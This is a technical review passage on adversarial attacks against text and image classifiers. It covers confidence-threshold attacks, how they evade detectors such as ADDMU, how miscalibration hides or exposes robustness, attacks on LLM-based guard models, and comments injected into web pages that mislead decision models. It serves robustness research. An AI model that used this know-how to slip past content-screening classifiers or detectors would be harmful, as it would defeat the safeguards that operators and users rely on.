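The target is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and κ (kappa) is the margin. The quantity that the attack minimizes falls as the target's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and it stops falling when the target leads by κ. With κ = 0, going past the decision boundary doesn't lower the quantity any further.

With two classes, a logit margin of 2.20 is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.9. With more classes, the same margin is a weaker requirement, because it compares the target class only with the highest-scoring other class, while the probability depends on all of them. If all the other classes score equally, a margin of 2.20 gives the target class a probability of 75% with four classes and 50% with ten. Guaranteeing 90% with four classes requires a margin of ln 27, or about 3.30.

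Carlini and Wagner wanted confident errors because they expected such errors to transfer better between networks. An image that barely fools one network may not fool another whose boundary is in a slightly different place. They tested this on two handwritten-digit networks, each trained on half of the data. The share of images that also fooled the second network rose steadily to nearly 100% as κ increased from 0 to 20. They then tested defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on another network's probabilities and had seemed to stop nearly all attacks. Transfer to the distilled network reached 100% only at κ = 40. These margins are far stricter than a confidence threshold of 0.9. With ten classes, a lead of 20 leaves the other nine with a combined probability of less than one in 50 million.

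Other image studies confirm that errors are harder to cause when the attack demands more confidence. In *TREND* (2020), raising κ from 0 to 30 made adversarial images transfer better but required larger changes to them. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that a higher κ lowered the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack. In *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), transfer to a distilled network improved up to κ = 50 and then declined for most choices of target class, because examples with a higher κ were hard to make even on the undefended network.

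The benefit of a higher κ is less certain. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of real computer vision settings, concluded that κ is a poor measure of how well attacks transfer between models, and that raising it does not reliably make them transfer better.

When a model has been trained to resist attacks, an apparent confident error may actually be a correct answer. *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018) asked people to label altered images. The high-confidence alterations for the defended model turned the image into one of the target class, so the model's answer was correct, whereas the alterations for an undefended model didn't change what people saw.

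Attackers also have a reason to want confident errors on the model under attack, since these can be harder to detect. Yin and colleagues tested a simple detector that flags a text when the model's confidence is low, set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered texts. The detector caught 64% of the film-review sentences altered by TextFooler when the attack stopped at the first label change, but only 31% when the attack continued until the model's confidence reached 0.9.

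### When one edit covers the whole distance

A text attacker has to change at least one whole letter at a time, so the first edit that changes the label may move the text well past the decision boundary, whereas an image attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts and stop just past it.

In two one-letter examples from HotFlip, the edit that caused the error also pushed confidence past 0.9, so the threshold required no extra edits. Changing "mood" to "mooP" raised the probability of Science/Technology from at most 43% to 95%, an increase of at least 3.2 in log-odds. Changing "opposition" to "oBposition" raised the log-odds of Business by at least 3.8. Both increases are more than twice the largest gain in the worked example.

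The first wrong answer is more likely to be confident when each edit produces a larger jump. For a rough calculation, suppose every edit adds the same amount to the wrong label's lead, and the boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere within the step that crosses it. If each edit adds 1.5, the first wrong answer never reaches the lead of 2.20 needed to pass the 0.9 threshold. If each adds 4.4, half of the first wrong answers pass it.

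The low-confidence zone may also be narrow. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) argues that a model has low confidence only near its decision boundaries and high confidence everywhere else. If so, a model can be just as confident on the wrong side of a boundary as on the right one. The zone's width relative to the effect of one edit depends on the scale of the model's logits, which training and temperature both affect.

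On HotFlip's news classifier, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the average number of edits by about 29%, whereas it doubled the number in the worked example. This suggests that large jumps in confidence were fairly common on the news classifier.

Gao and colleagues report that 90% of the texts DeepWordBug altered in a collection of spam and ordinary emails made the model give a wrong answer with confidence above 0.9. But the attack could make up to 30 character edits per email and didn't stop when the label changed, so many of these texts may have first caused a low-confidence error that became more confident with further edits.

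## How much success is lost when the wrong answer must reach 90% confidence?

Yin and colleagues measured this most directly. They ran the same attacks on the same BERT classifiers twice, first stopping when the label changed and then continuing until the wrong class reached a set probability. On news articles, the strongest attack lost about 5% of its successes and the weaker ones lost about a third.

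### Where ordinary attacks stop

An attack that stops at the first wrong label can leave the model with low confidence in that label. In an example from *FastWordBug* (2020), a classifier assigned a news item about Tyrannosaurus rex to Science/Technology with 47.80% confidence. Changing "during" to "durnig" moved it to Business with 52.52% confidence. In another example, a classifier assigned a text about a gardening firm to Company with 98.16% confidence. Shortening "in" to "i" changed the label to Artist, with only 20.27% confidence. Both edits count as successes if any wrong label is enough, but their confidence is far below a 90% threshold.

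Hard-label attacks that start from a heavily altered text, such as *HQA-Attack* (2024), also end up near the decision boundary, because each original word they restore brings the text closer to it.

### The same attacks, run twice

Yin and colleagues tested four black-box attacks on BERT models. TextFooler and BAE replace words, while TextBugger and a search method by Pruthi and colleagues misspell them. The models were trained on film-review sentences (SST-2), Yelp reviews, AG's News and SNLI, where the model judges how one sentence relates to another.

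The researchers set the threshold at 0.9, or 0.7 for SNLI, so that the model was about as confident on altered texts as on unaltered ones. They kept all other limits on the attacks the same.

| Attack | Texts | Success, any error | Success at the threshold | Successes lost | Average queries, any error | Average queries, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Film reviews | 95.1% | 94.8% | 0.3% | 95 | 108 |
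| TextFooler | Yelp | 93.8% | 93.7% | 0.1% | 476 | 496 |
| TextFooler | AG's News | 81.4% | 77.4% | 5% | 334 | 366 |
| TextFooler | SNLI | 96.7% | 91.4% | 5% | 59 | 70 |
| BAE | Film reviews | 58.9% | 52.2% | 11% | 61 | 64 |
| BAE | Yelp | 53.7% | 48.8% | 9% | 320 | 323 |
| BAE | AG's News | 14.3% | 9.7% | 32% | 123 | 120 |
| BAE | SNLI | 64.0% | 51.3% | 20% | 43 | 45 |
| Pruthi | Film reviews | 36.0% | 27.3% | 24% | 327 | 326 |
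| Pruthi | Yelp | 11.5% | 9.1% | 21% | 1,678 | 1,681 |
| Pruthi | AG's News | 11.1% | 7.4% | 33% | 792 | 791 |
| Pruthi | SNLI | 74.4% | 50.9% | 32% | 103 | 104 |

At the 90% confidence threshold, TextBugger succeeded on 62.6% of film reviews, 81.3% of Yelp reviews, 45.3% of news articles and 81.2% of SNLI pairs. Its success rate was between those of TextFooler and BAE on all four datasets.

On AG's News, the three attacks in the table lost similar numbers of percentage points: 4.0 for TextFooler, 4.6 for BAE and 3.7 for Pruthi. The gap between TextFooler and BAE stayed at about 67 points, but the loss was a much larger share of BAE's original 14% success rate than of TextFooler's 81%. TextFooler caused 5.7 times as many errors as BAE without the threshold and 8 times as many with it. On SNLI, by contrast, TextFooler's lead over Pruthi grew from 22 points to 40.

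### Spare edits

The losses fit the earlier explanation that a threshold mainly hurts attacks that have few possible edits left after the label changes. All three attacks lost the smallest share of their successes on Yelp reviews, which average 153 words and offer many more places to edit. On SNLI, the attacks could change only one sentence of each pair, with an average length of eight words. BAE and Pruthi lost more points there than on any other dataset, even though the threshold was only 0.7.

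TextFooler's query counts rose by between 4% and 19%, so it kept searching only briefly after the first error. Pruthi's counts hardly changed, which suggests the attack had usually used up its permitted edits.

These results depend heavily on the attack settings. In the comparison by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the same Pruthi search succeeded on 90% of AG's News articles, changing 6.3 characters on average. Its 11.1% success rate in this study therefore probably reflects a tight edit limit, and an attacker allowed more misspellings might lose far less at the 0.9 threshold. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that researchers should report failed attacks together with the search procedure and not treat the failures as evidence that a model is robust.

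### Two problems with the figures

TextFooler's reported success rate of 94.8% on film reviews is probably a mistake. The paper also reports that the attack failed on 6.54% of the texts, which is too many for that rate. The figures for BAE and Pruthi on the same dataset imply that 94.8% of the texts were eligible for the attack, so this number may have ended up in the wrong column. If so, the success rate would be 1 − 6.54/94.8, or 93.1%.

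Another test in the paper suggests a larger loss. Yin and colleagues trained BERT on 80% of the film-review training data and attacked it with TextFooler. The success rate was 94.3% when any error counted and 88.7% at the threshold, so the attack lost 6% of its successes.

The second problem is that, on all the datasets, the attacks that ran to the threshold appear to have started from more texts than the ordinary attacks did. Judging by the figures for AG's News, they started from 97% of all texts instead of 95%. This is probably because the program skips only texts that already meet the attack's goal. A text that the model already gets wrong with 60% confidence doesn't meet the 90% goal, so the program attacks it and can count it as a success.

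The real losses may therefore be larger than those in the table. If the attacks pushed all of these extra news articles past 0.9, the success rate on articles the model originally classified correctly would be about 8% for BAE and just under 6% for Pruthi, so each would have lost almost half of its successes. TextFooler's loss would still be between 5% and 6%.

### Does refusing uncertain answers help?

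An operator can have the system withhold answers below a confidence cutoff, but an attacker can respond by aiming for a wrong answer with higher confidence.

Yin and colleagues tested the low-confidence detector described earlier alongside five others, including their own, ADDMU. RDE and DIST check whether the classifier's internal representation of a text resembles those of training texts in the predicted class. The perplexity detector uses a language model to measure how unusual the wording is. FGWS replaces rare words with common ones and checks whether the classifier's confidence falls.

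The table shows the share of TextFooler's altered texts that each detector caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered texts.

| Detector | Film reviews, ordinary | Film reviews, far-boundary | AG's News, ordinary | AG's News, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 64.0% | 31.2% | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| RDE | 62.9% | 31.9% | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| DIST | 64.0% | 20.7% | 94.5% | 66.6% |
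| Perplexity | 31.2% | 41.9% | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| FGWS | 62.9% | 61.8% | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% | 62.0% | 99.2% | 97.5% |

On far-boundary film reviews, RDE and DIST did about as badly as the low-confidence detector, or worse. Yin and colleagues suggest that these two methods only approximate the classifier's confidence. They found that RDE mostly caught texts whose top two classes had similar probabilities and missed those with a wide gap.

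The claim that RDE and DIST do worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples is too harsh. It is based on a benchmark F1 score of 50%, which a detector would get by flagging half of all texts at random. A detector that flagged 10% of texts at random would catch 10% of the altered ones and have an F1 score of about 17%. RDE caught 31.9% of the altered texts at the same 10% false-alarm rate.

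The low-confidence detector still catches some far-boundary film reviews, all of which have a confidence of at least 0.9, so its cutoff must be above 0.9. BERT must therefore be more than 90% confident on at least nine in ten unaltered reviews. An attacker who knew the exact cutoff could avoid this detector by aiming just above it, although fewer attacks would reach that confidence.

An attacker facing a detector cares how many errors get past it. A rough estimate is TextFooler's success rate multiplied by the share of altered texts that the detector misses.

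| Texts | Low-confidence detector, ordinary attack | Low-confidence detector, attack to the threshold | ADDMU, ordinary attack | ADDMU, attack to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 34% | 65% | 31% | 36% |
| Yelp | 24% | 32% | 20% | 25% |
| AG's News | 4% | 14% | 1% | 2% |
| SNLI | 42% | 67% | 30% | 42% |

On film reviews, aiming for 0.9 confidence in the wrong answer nearly doubles the number of errors that get past the low-confidence detector, even though the attack succeeds slightly less often. On AG's News, the detector still stops most of the errors.

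That protection depends on the model. With RoBERTa in place of BERT, the low-confidence detector caught 93.5% of TextFooler's ordinary attacks on news articles but only 30.5% of its far-boundary attacks. It caught 12.5% of Pruthi's far-boundary misspellings, hardly more than the 10% of unaltered texts it flags by mistake.

Some defences ignore a detector's alarm when the classifier is highly confident. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack that sets off the detector instead of fooling the classifier, often by adding a single word. One defence against it cancels the alarm if the classifier's confidence is above a set value. A far-boundary example would also get through if the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer were above that value.

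### How ADDMU measures uncertainty

ADDMU looks for signs that the model's answer is fragile even when its confidence is high. It is based on the expectation that adversarial examples differ from the model's training texts. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) starts from the same idea, and *DA3* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that successful attacks produce texts that differ statistically from the originals.

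One measure, data uncertainty, tests how much the answer depends on particular words. ADDMU makes 100 copies of a text, hides between 10% and 40% of the words at random, and records the probability of the class predicted for the original text. Data uncertainty is 1 minus the average of these probabilities. If the predicted class has a probability of 95% on the original text but averages 70% across the copies, data uncertainty is 0.30. An error that depends on one or two altered words should often disappear when those words are hidden.

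The other measure is model uncertainty. ADDMU keeps the words the same but runs the classifier 10 times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and calculates how much the probabilities vary between runs.

ADDMU then compares both measures with those of ordinary texts. Suppose 4% of ordinary texts have a data uncertainty at least as high as the text being tested, and 10% have a model uncertainty at least as high. These shares, 0.04 and 0.10, are p-values. Fisher's method combines them through their product, t, which is 0.004. If the two measures were independent, the chance of an ordinary text having a product this small would be

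t × (1 − ln t) = 0.004 × 6.52 = 0.026

A smaller product indicates a more suspicious text. The measures probably aren't fully independent, but this matters little in practice because the operator can set the cutoff by checking how many ordinary texts it flags.

This takes over 100 extra runs of the classifier per text. The benefit also varies. On BERT, FGWS caught 61.8% of TextFooler's far-boundary film reviews and ADDMU caught 62.0%, though another table in the same paper gives 59.4% for ADDMU. FGWS caught 20.4% of BAE's far-boundary reviews, while ADDMU caught 51.4%. On RoBERTa, ADDMU caught 54.6% of TextFooler's far-boundary film reviews, less than the low-confidence detector's 55.3%.

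Yin and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to evade ADDMU. Their far-boundary attack aimed only for high confidence, which is what the low-confidence detector measures. An attacker who could run the model privately could also measure data and model uncertainty and search for edits that keep both low, so ADDMU's results may overstate how well it would detect such an attack.

Training on adversarial examples gave limited protection. Without it, TextFooler succeeded on 94.3% of film reviews when any error counted and on 88.7% when the wrong answer had to reach 90% confidence. Training on ordinary adversarial examples lowered these rates to 87.2% and 82.3%. Training on far-boundary examples lowered them to 90.2% and 77.1%, so each kind of training worked best against the kind of example it used.

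### Did the true labels survive?

Pushing the model to a confident error did little additional visible damage to the texts. Human ratings of how well the meaning survived were almost the same for the ordinary and far-boundary attacks. An automatic checker also found little difference in grammar. On film reviews, the ordinary attacks multiplied the number of errors in the original texts by 1.117, and the far-boundary attacks by 1.129. For Yelp, the factors were 1.209 and 1.233.

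These averages can include texts whose correct label changed. One film review said that most new movies have "a bright sheen". BAE changed "bright" to "bad", which made the sentence negative, so the classifier's new answer was right.

Yin and colleagues asked crowd workers to relabel reviews altered by the ordinary attacks. The workers gave the opposite label to a larger share of the texts that ADDMU failed to detect than of those it detected.

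| Attack and texts | Label changed, texts ADDMU caught | Label changed, texts ADDMU missed |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, film reviews | 12.9% | 36.0% |
| BAE, film reviews | 13.6% | 59.7% |
| TextFooler, Yelp | 21.1% | 41.1% |
| BAE, Yelp | 22.9% | 42.5% |

ADDMU caught 45.9% of the film reviews that BAE altered. Weighting the caught and missed reviews by their shares suggests that the label changed in about 39% of BAE's successes, and the same calculation gives about 20% for TextFooler. Removing these texts would lower BAE's success rate from 58.9% to about 36% and TextFooler's from 95.1% to about 76%. The true success rates are probably somewhat higher, because some of the label changes will be ordinary mistakes by the workers.

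A detector may therefore miss some texts because they really belong to the class the model predicted. This could partly explain why ADDMU catches fewer of BAE's film reviews than TextFooler's. *TextShield* (2023) also found TextFooler easier to detect than some weaker attacks.

The workers didn't relabel the far-boundary texts. Replacing "bright" with "bad", for example, could easily make the model both correct and highly confident, so some of the successes at 0.9 may not be errors.

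### The missing comparison with gradients

Yin and colleagues compared black-box attacks only with other black-box attacks. No later study appears to have run gradient-guided and black-box attacks to the same confidence threshold, with the same edits and budgets.

Later comparisons count any wrong answer as a success, regardless of confidence. *TextGrad* (2022) compared attacks that were allowed to change the same share of words. The table includes BAE-R, the version of BAE that only replaces words.

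| Attack | 5% of words | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad (gradients) | 31.56% | 56.78% | 88.74% | 95.81% |
| HotFlip (gradients) | 9.26% | 27.48% | 49.65% | 59.96% |
| TextFooler | 14.56% | 42.69% | 75.41% | 86.67% |
| BAE-R | 20.11% | 53.60% | 81.31% | 89.03% |

The two gradient attacks had the highest and lowest success rates in the table, so access to gradients alone doesn't determine the result. TextGrad led BAE-R by 11 points when only 5% of the words could change, but by 3 to 7 points at the larger budgets shown. A confidence threshold also leaves an attacker with fewer spare edits, so TextGrad's lead might grow at a threshold of 0.9, but this test can't confirm that.

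Luo and Zhao tested their detector of malicious web requests against four black-box attacks and one that uses gradients to rank words. They found it especially vulnerable to the gradient-based attack, but they measured accuracy after the attack, which counts errors at any confidence. They also warn against comparing the gradient-based attack's query count directly with those of the black-box attacks, because gradients give it extra information.

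On AG's News, HotFlip's beam search exceeded 90% success at a threshold of 0.9, while TextFooler reached 77.4%. The 13-point gap can't be attributed to HotFlip's use of gradients, because HotFlip misspelled words to attack a character-level network from 2016, while TextFooler swapped in synonyms to attack BERT.

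## Can a badly calibrated model distort the comparison?

The 13-point gap between HotFlip and TextFooler is also hard to interpret because the comparison assumes that a confidence of 0.9 means the same on both classifiers. Two models can give every text the same label and still report very different confidence. The same threshold then sets a different standard for each model, and an attack that uses the probabilities to guide its search may succeed on one and fail on the other.

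### Calibration and temperature

In a calibrated model, 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 80% should be correct, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its number of predictions. Suppose half of a model's predictions have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85%, while the other half have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 68%. The gaps are 10 and 2 points, so the expected calibration error is 6 points.

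Modern networks tend to be overconfident, according to the same paper. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence. In one image test, the error rate fell from 29% to 27% during a phase of training in which the probabilities became less accurate.

The simplest correction for bad calibration is to divide all the logits by one number, the temperature, before softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class never changes.

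Suppose a two-class model misclassifies an altered text, with a logit of 2.0 for the wrong class and 0.5 for the right one.

| Temperature | Logits after division | Confidence in the wrong class | Success at τ = 0.9? | Original lead needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 and 1.0 | 95% | Yes | 1.10 |
| 1 | 2.0 and 0.5 | 82% | No | 2.20 |
| 2 | 1.0 and 0.25 | 68% | No | 4.39 |

The error is the same in all three rows, but it passes the 0.9 threshold only in the first. The last column multiplies the 2.20-logit lead calculated earlier by the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the attacker has to push the original logits four times as far apart as at 0.5.

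### Same labels, different success rates

Temperature can also change how many errors an attack finds. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to label Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. They then sharpened its outputs with a very low temperature or flattened them with a very high one. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 88.96% in every case.

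The table shows the model's accuracy under TextFooler, BAE, DeepWordBug and PWWS, another attack that swaps words for synonyms. In some rows the attacker first rescales the model's outputs, either by calibrating them or by tuning the temperature to make the attack as strong as possible.

| Outputs | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% | 31.39% |
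| Sharpened | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% | 37.71% |
| Sharpened, attacker calibrates | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% | 31.39% |
| Sharpened, attacker tunes | 17.82% | 20.90% | 21.06% | 31.39% |
| Flattened | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% | 31.21% |
| Flattened, attacker calibrates | 21.89% | 27.58% | 31.52% | 31.52% |
| Flattened, attacker tunes | 17.82% | 20.86% | 21.98% | 31.44% |

Sharpening cut TextFooler's attack success rate from 80% to 39% and DeepWordBug's from 77% to 26%, even though the model would have given every altered text the same label without it. BAE went from the weakest attack, with a 65% success rate against the normal outputs, to the strongest, with 58% against the sharpened ones. Anyone who tested only the sharpened model would be wrong about which attack is best.

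The effect was larger on AG's News. DeepWordBug's success rate fell from 51% to 6% with sharpened outputs and to 19% with flattened ones.

### Why the attacker loses the signal

Suppose the right class leads by 5 logits. One edit would cut the lead to 4.5 and another would cut it to 3, so the second is better. The table shows the probability of the right class at three temperatures.

| Temperature | No edit | Weak edit | Strong edit |
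|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.33% | 98.90% | 95.26% |
| 1,000 | 50.125% | 50.113% | 50.075% |

At a temperature of 0.1, all three probabilities are within a ten-billionth of a percentage point of 100%. The strong edit still lowers the probability more than the weak one, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds all three to exactly 1. With two classes, temperature never changes the order of the edits, so rounding is probably the main reason the search fails.

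Rounding would also explain why flattening did less damage on film reviews. The flattened model's average confidence on unaltered reviews was 50.00007%, about a dozen 32-bit steps above 50%, which is enough to show a large effect but not a small one.

To measure how much sharpening disrupts the search, Raina and colleagues ranked the words of each review by importance, once with normal outputs and once with sharpened ones. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler.

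The gradient of the probability also weakens, leaving an attacker who follows it with almost no signal. With two classes, the slope of the probability with respect to the lead is p(1 − p)/T, where p is the probability and T the temperature. At a lead of 5 logits, the slope is 0.0066 at a temperature of 1 and about 2 × 10⁻²¹ at 0.1.

The experiment doesn't test this directly, because all four attacks rank words by querying the model. The paper calls DeepWordBug a white-box attack, but Gao and colleagues designed it as a black-box one. For text attacks that use gradients, the argument relies on the arithmetic and on similar findings with image classifiers.

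### Who can undo it

To calibrate the outputs, the attacker collects some labelled texts and finds the temperature that maximizes the probability of their true labels. The attacker then uses the rescaled outputs to search for damaging edits and submits the edited texts to the original model. Temperature doesn't affect which label is most probable, so an edit that changes the label in the rescaled outputs also changes it in the original model.

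Calibration removed almost all of the sharpened model's apparent robustness. DeepWordBug's success rate returned to 76%, compared with 77% on normal outputs. The same method didn't work on the flattened model, whose average confidence was still 50.00002% after calibration. Raina and colleagues suggest that it failed because the right temperature had to lie in the narrow range between 0 and 1. They got better results by tuning the temperature, which meant running DeepWordBug on validation texts at various temperatures and keeping the one that gave the lowest accuracy.

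A white-box attacker has access to the logits and can therefore always rescale them. The attacker can also avoid the problem by searching on the logits directly, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does.

A score-based attacker can rescale only if the service returns enough digits. The log-odds of a probability equal the lead divided by the temperature, so 99.99% and 99.9999% correspond to 9.2 and 13.8, which are easy to tell apart. If the service rounds both to 100%, the attacker can't distinguish them. Calibrating requires only predictions on ordinary texts, so a service is less likely to notice and block it than tuning, which requires many similar queries.

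A hard-label attacker can't rescale but doesn't need to, since temperature leaves the labels unchanged.

Poor calibration can therefore exaggerate the value of white-box access. If a service rounds the probabilities from an overconfident model, a score-based attacker can no longer see small changes in them, but a white-box attacker still can. Some of the gap in their success rates then comes from how the service reports its scores.

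### Overconfidence by accident

Developers can create this problem without changing the temperature. Raina and colleagues traced one case to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient to a fixed size at each training step. Adding it to ordinary training raised the model's average confidence on unaltered reviews from 97.08% to 99.96%. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.82% to 47.22%, but fell to 18.79% once the attacker calibrated the outputs.

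The same thing happened with DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training that includes this step. Accuracy under DeepWordBug was 66.73% before calibration and 22.89% after. Examples built on the normal model and transferred to the DDi-AT model lowered accuracy to 48.53%, so a transfer attack partly avoided the problem.

Real improvements remain after calibration. Training on DeepWordBug's examples gave 37.43% accuracy under that attack before calibration and 37.45% after it. Training with a temperature of 200 also helped, because the model compensated by learning logits that were further apart. In models trained with gradient normalisation, the high temperature raised accuracy after calibration from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug and from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point.

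Other defences may need the same check. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences for text models, reports that two methods, TTSO and TTSO++, recalibrate confidence by softening predictions. Softening could make a model more robust, or it could just hide the signal that attacks use, as flattening did on AG's News. Repeating the attacks on rescaled outputs would show which.

### What happens to a 0.9 threshold

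Average confidence on the reviews that PWWS altered was 86.04% for the normal model, 99.95% for the sharpened one and 50.00004% for the flattened one.

The sharpened model's confidence averages 99.95%, so it can fall below 0.9 on at most about 0.5% of the reviews. The model misclassified about 41% of the altered reviews, so at least 98% of its errors must pass the threshold, while none of the flattened model's errors can.

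If the attacker rescales the outputs first, PWWS makes both models misclassify, at any confidence, about 77% of the reviews they originally got right. At a threshold of 0.9, its success rate would probably stay close to 77% on the sharpened model and would be zero on the flattened one, even though the two are the same network with different divisors. Sharpening makes the model look robust when any error counts, but it removes nearly all the protection that a confidence threshold might have given.

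### Making thresholds comparable

One remedy is to calibrate each model on unaltered text before applying the threshold. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) similarly recommends temperature scaling because it removes a major source of confusion when comparing different models' calibration.

Calibration lowered the sharpened DeBERTa's average confidence on unaltered reviews to 90.36%, close to its accuracy of 88.96%. Its calibrated confidence averaged 75.88% on reviews altered by PWWS. The normal model has the same logits, so calibrating it should give about the same figures. Without calibration, its confidence averaged 97.08% on unaltered reviews and 86.04% on altered ones, so even an ordinary model can make a threshold of 0.9 easier to reach than it should be.

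The size of the correction varies widely between models. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) fitted temperatures to guard models, which are language models that screen text for harmful content. After training for robustness, one model needed a temperature of 0.57 and another needed 5.0. With two classes, a calibrated confidence of 0.9 then requires the top class to lead by 1.2 logits before scaling in the first model and by 11 in the second. Models with a temperature of 5.0 still had calibration errors above 20% after the correction.

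The temperature also depends on the texts used to fit it. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) fitted it on one small dataset and reused it on the others, because some datasets had no validation data. The reused temperature worked well for classifying responses, but another method did better on prompts.

The other remedy is to set the threshold by the model's average confidence on unaltered text, as Yin and colleagues did. This rule would put the threshold at about 99.98% for the sharpened DeBERTa and 50.00007% for the flattened one.

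A percentile, such as the confidence that 80% of unaltered texts exceed, would be a more reliable threshold than an average. With two classes, temperature doesn't change how texts rank by confidence, so the same altered texts would pass at any temperature, apart from rounding. With more classes, the ranking can change somewhat because confidence depends on all the logits. A percentile also matches the operator's decision about how much ordinary text the system should handle alone.

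Both remedies make only the threshold comparable. The attack must also search on the rescaled outputs, or it may miss errors that would have counted as successes.

### Calibrated until attacked

Good calibration on ordinary text may not last under attack. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four decision models, which choose from a list of options and return a probability for each without writing out their reasoning. The models had to click the right button on 1,440 simulated web pages. The attacker added a comment with either a false answer or a false reading of the page's figures.

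On unaltered pages, the average calibration error was 2.6%. It rose to 36.7% with false answers and 36.1% with false readings. When the comment gave a false answer, the accuracy of one model, Jev 1.13, fell from 94.79% to 36.81%, but its average confidence fell only from 92.99% to 83.37%. It got 838 tasks wrong that it had originally got right, 631 of them with a confidence of at least 0.8. Raising the confidence threshold sometimes increased the share of errors among the remaining answers.

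These comments change the text much more than a few typos do. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that conventional edits, including synonym swaps and search-based attacks, barely affect Jev. The results also varied between models. When Luna Decisions, another of the four, was given a false reading, its accuracy fell to 45.00%, but its average confidence also fell, to 54.79%, so a threshold would have stopped many more of its errors.

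Some language models state their confidence in words, such as "80%", and an attacker can target that number. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, adapted TextFooler and TextBugger to search for edits that lower it. Their attacks reduced average stated confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answer. Lowering confidence doesn't help an attacker who needs a confident error, but it can still push correct answers below an operator's threshold. The stated number doesn't come from a softmax over the classes, so dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't directly correct it. An operator could still set a threshold from the confidence the model states on ordinary questions.

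## Does gradient access still help against classifiers built on large language models?

The news classifier attacked in HotFlip read text letter by letter, and BERT, the target of many later tests, has about 110 million parameters. Developers now often build classifiers from language models with billions of parameters. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that scores each class, then train the model on labelled examples. An attacker with the parameters can still compute gradients for such a model, but the gradients no longer correspond to individual letters.

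### One letter, several tokens

Like BERT, large language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typo can break one token into several. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), misspelling "young" as "youneg" turns one token into two, "you" and "neg".

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how many tokens each edit alters in five families of tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Corrupting 10% of the characters at random altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens per changed character, while deleting 10% of the words altered 1.0 to 1.7 tokens per missing word.

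Counting altered tokens overstates the harm typos do. When a word edit and a character edit altered the same number of tokens, the word edit moved the model's representation of the text about three times as far. But how a model splits text into tokens still matters. With 10% of characters corrupted, a model that reads single characters kept 70% of its score on a sentence-similarity test, while three token-based models with the same extra training kept 49% to 55%. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those that split them into smaller pieces.

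Typos therefore remain useful to an attacker, who has to find good ones by querying the classifier, as Charmer does. White-box attackers have mostly turned to replacing whole tokens. Many leave the original text unchanged and optimise a short string of tokens appended to it, though a reader will usually notice the nonsense at the end.

### Six tasks and three attackers

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of such attacks on classifiers. They built classifiers from two families of language models and trained each classifier on 20,000 examples per task. Pythia is a set of research models trained on the same data, and the classifiers built from it had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is a newer family, which they tested from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

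All six tasks have two classes. The table gives the lowest accuracy on unaltered text among the classifiers of each size.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia | Smallest Qwen2.5 | Largest Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
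| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% | – | – |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% | – | – |

Appending tokens can't change the right answer on the last two tasks, because the instructions tell the model to ignore anything after the second password or word. For the other tasks, the researchers checked a sample of altered texts by hand.

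The simplest attacker, RandomToken, appends ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. If the classifier still gives the right answer, the attacker discards them and draws ten more, until the label changes or the budget runs out. This requires only the predicted class, so a hard-label attacker could do it.

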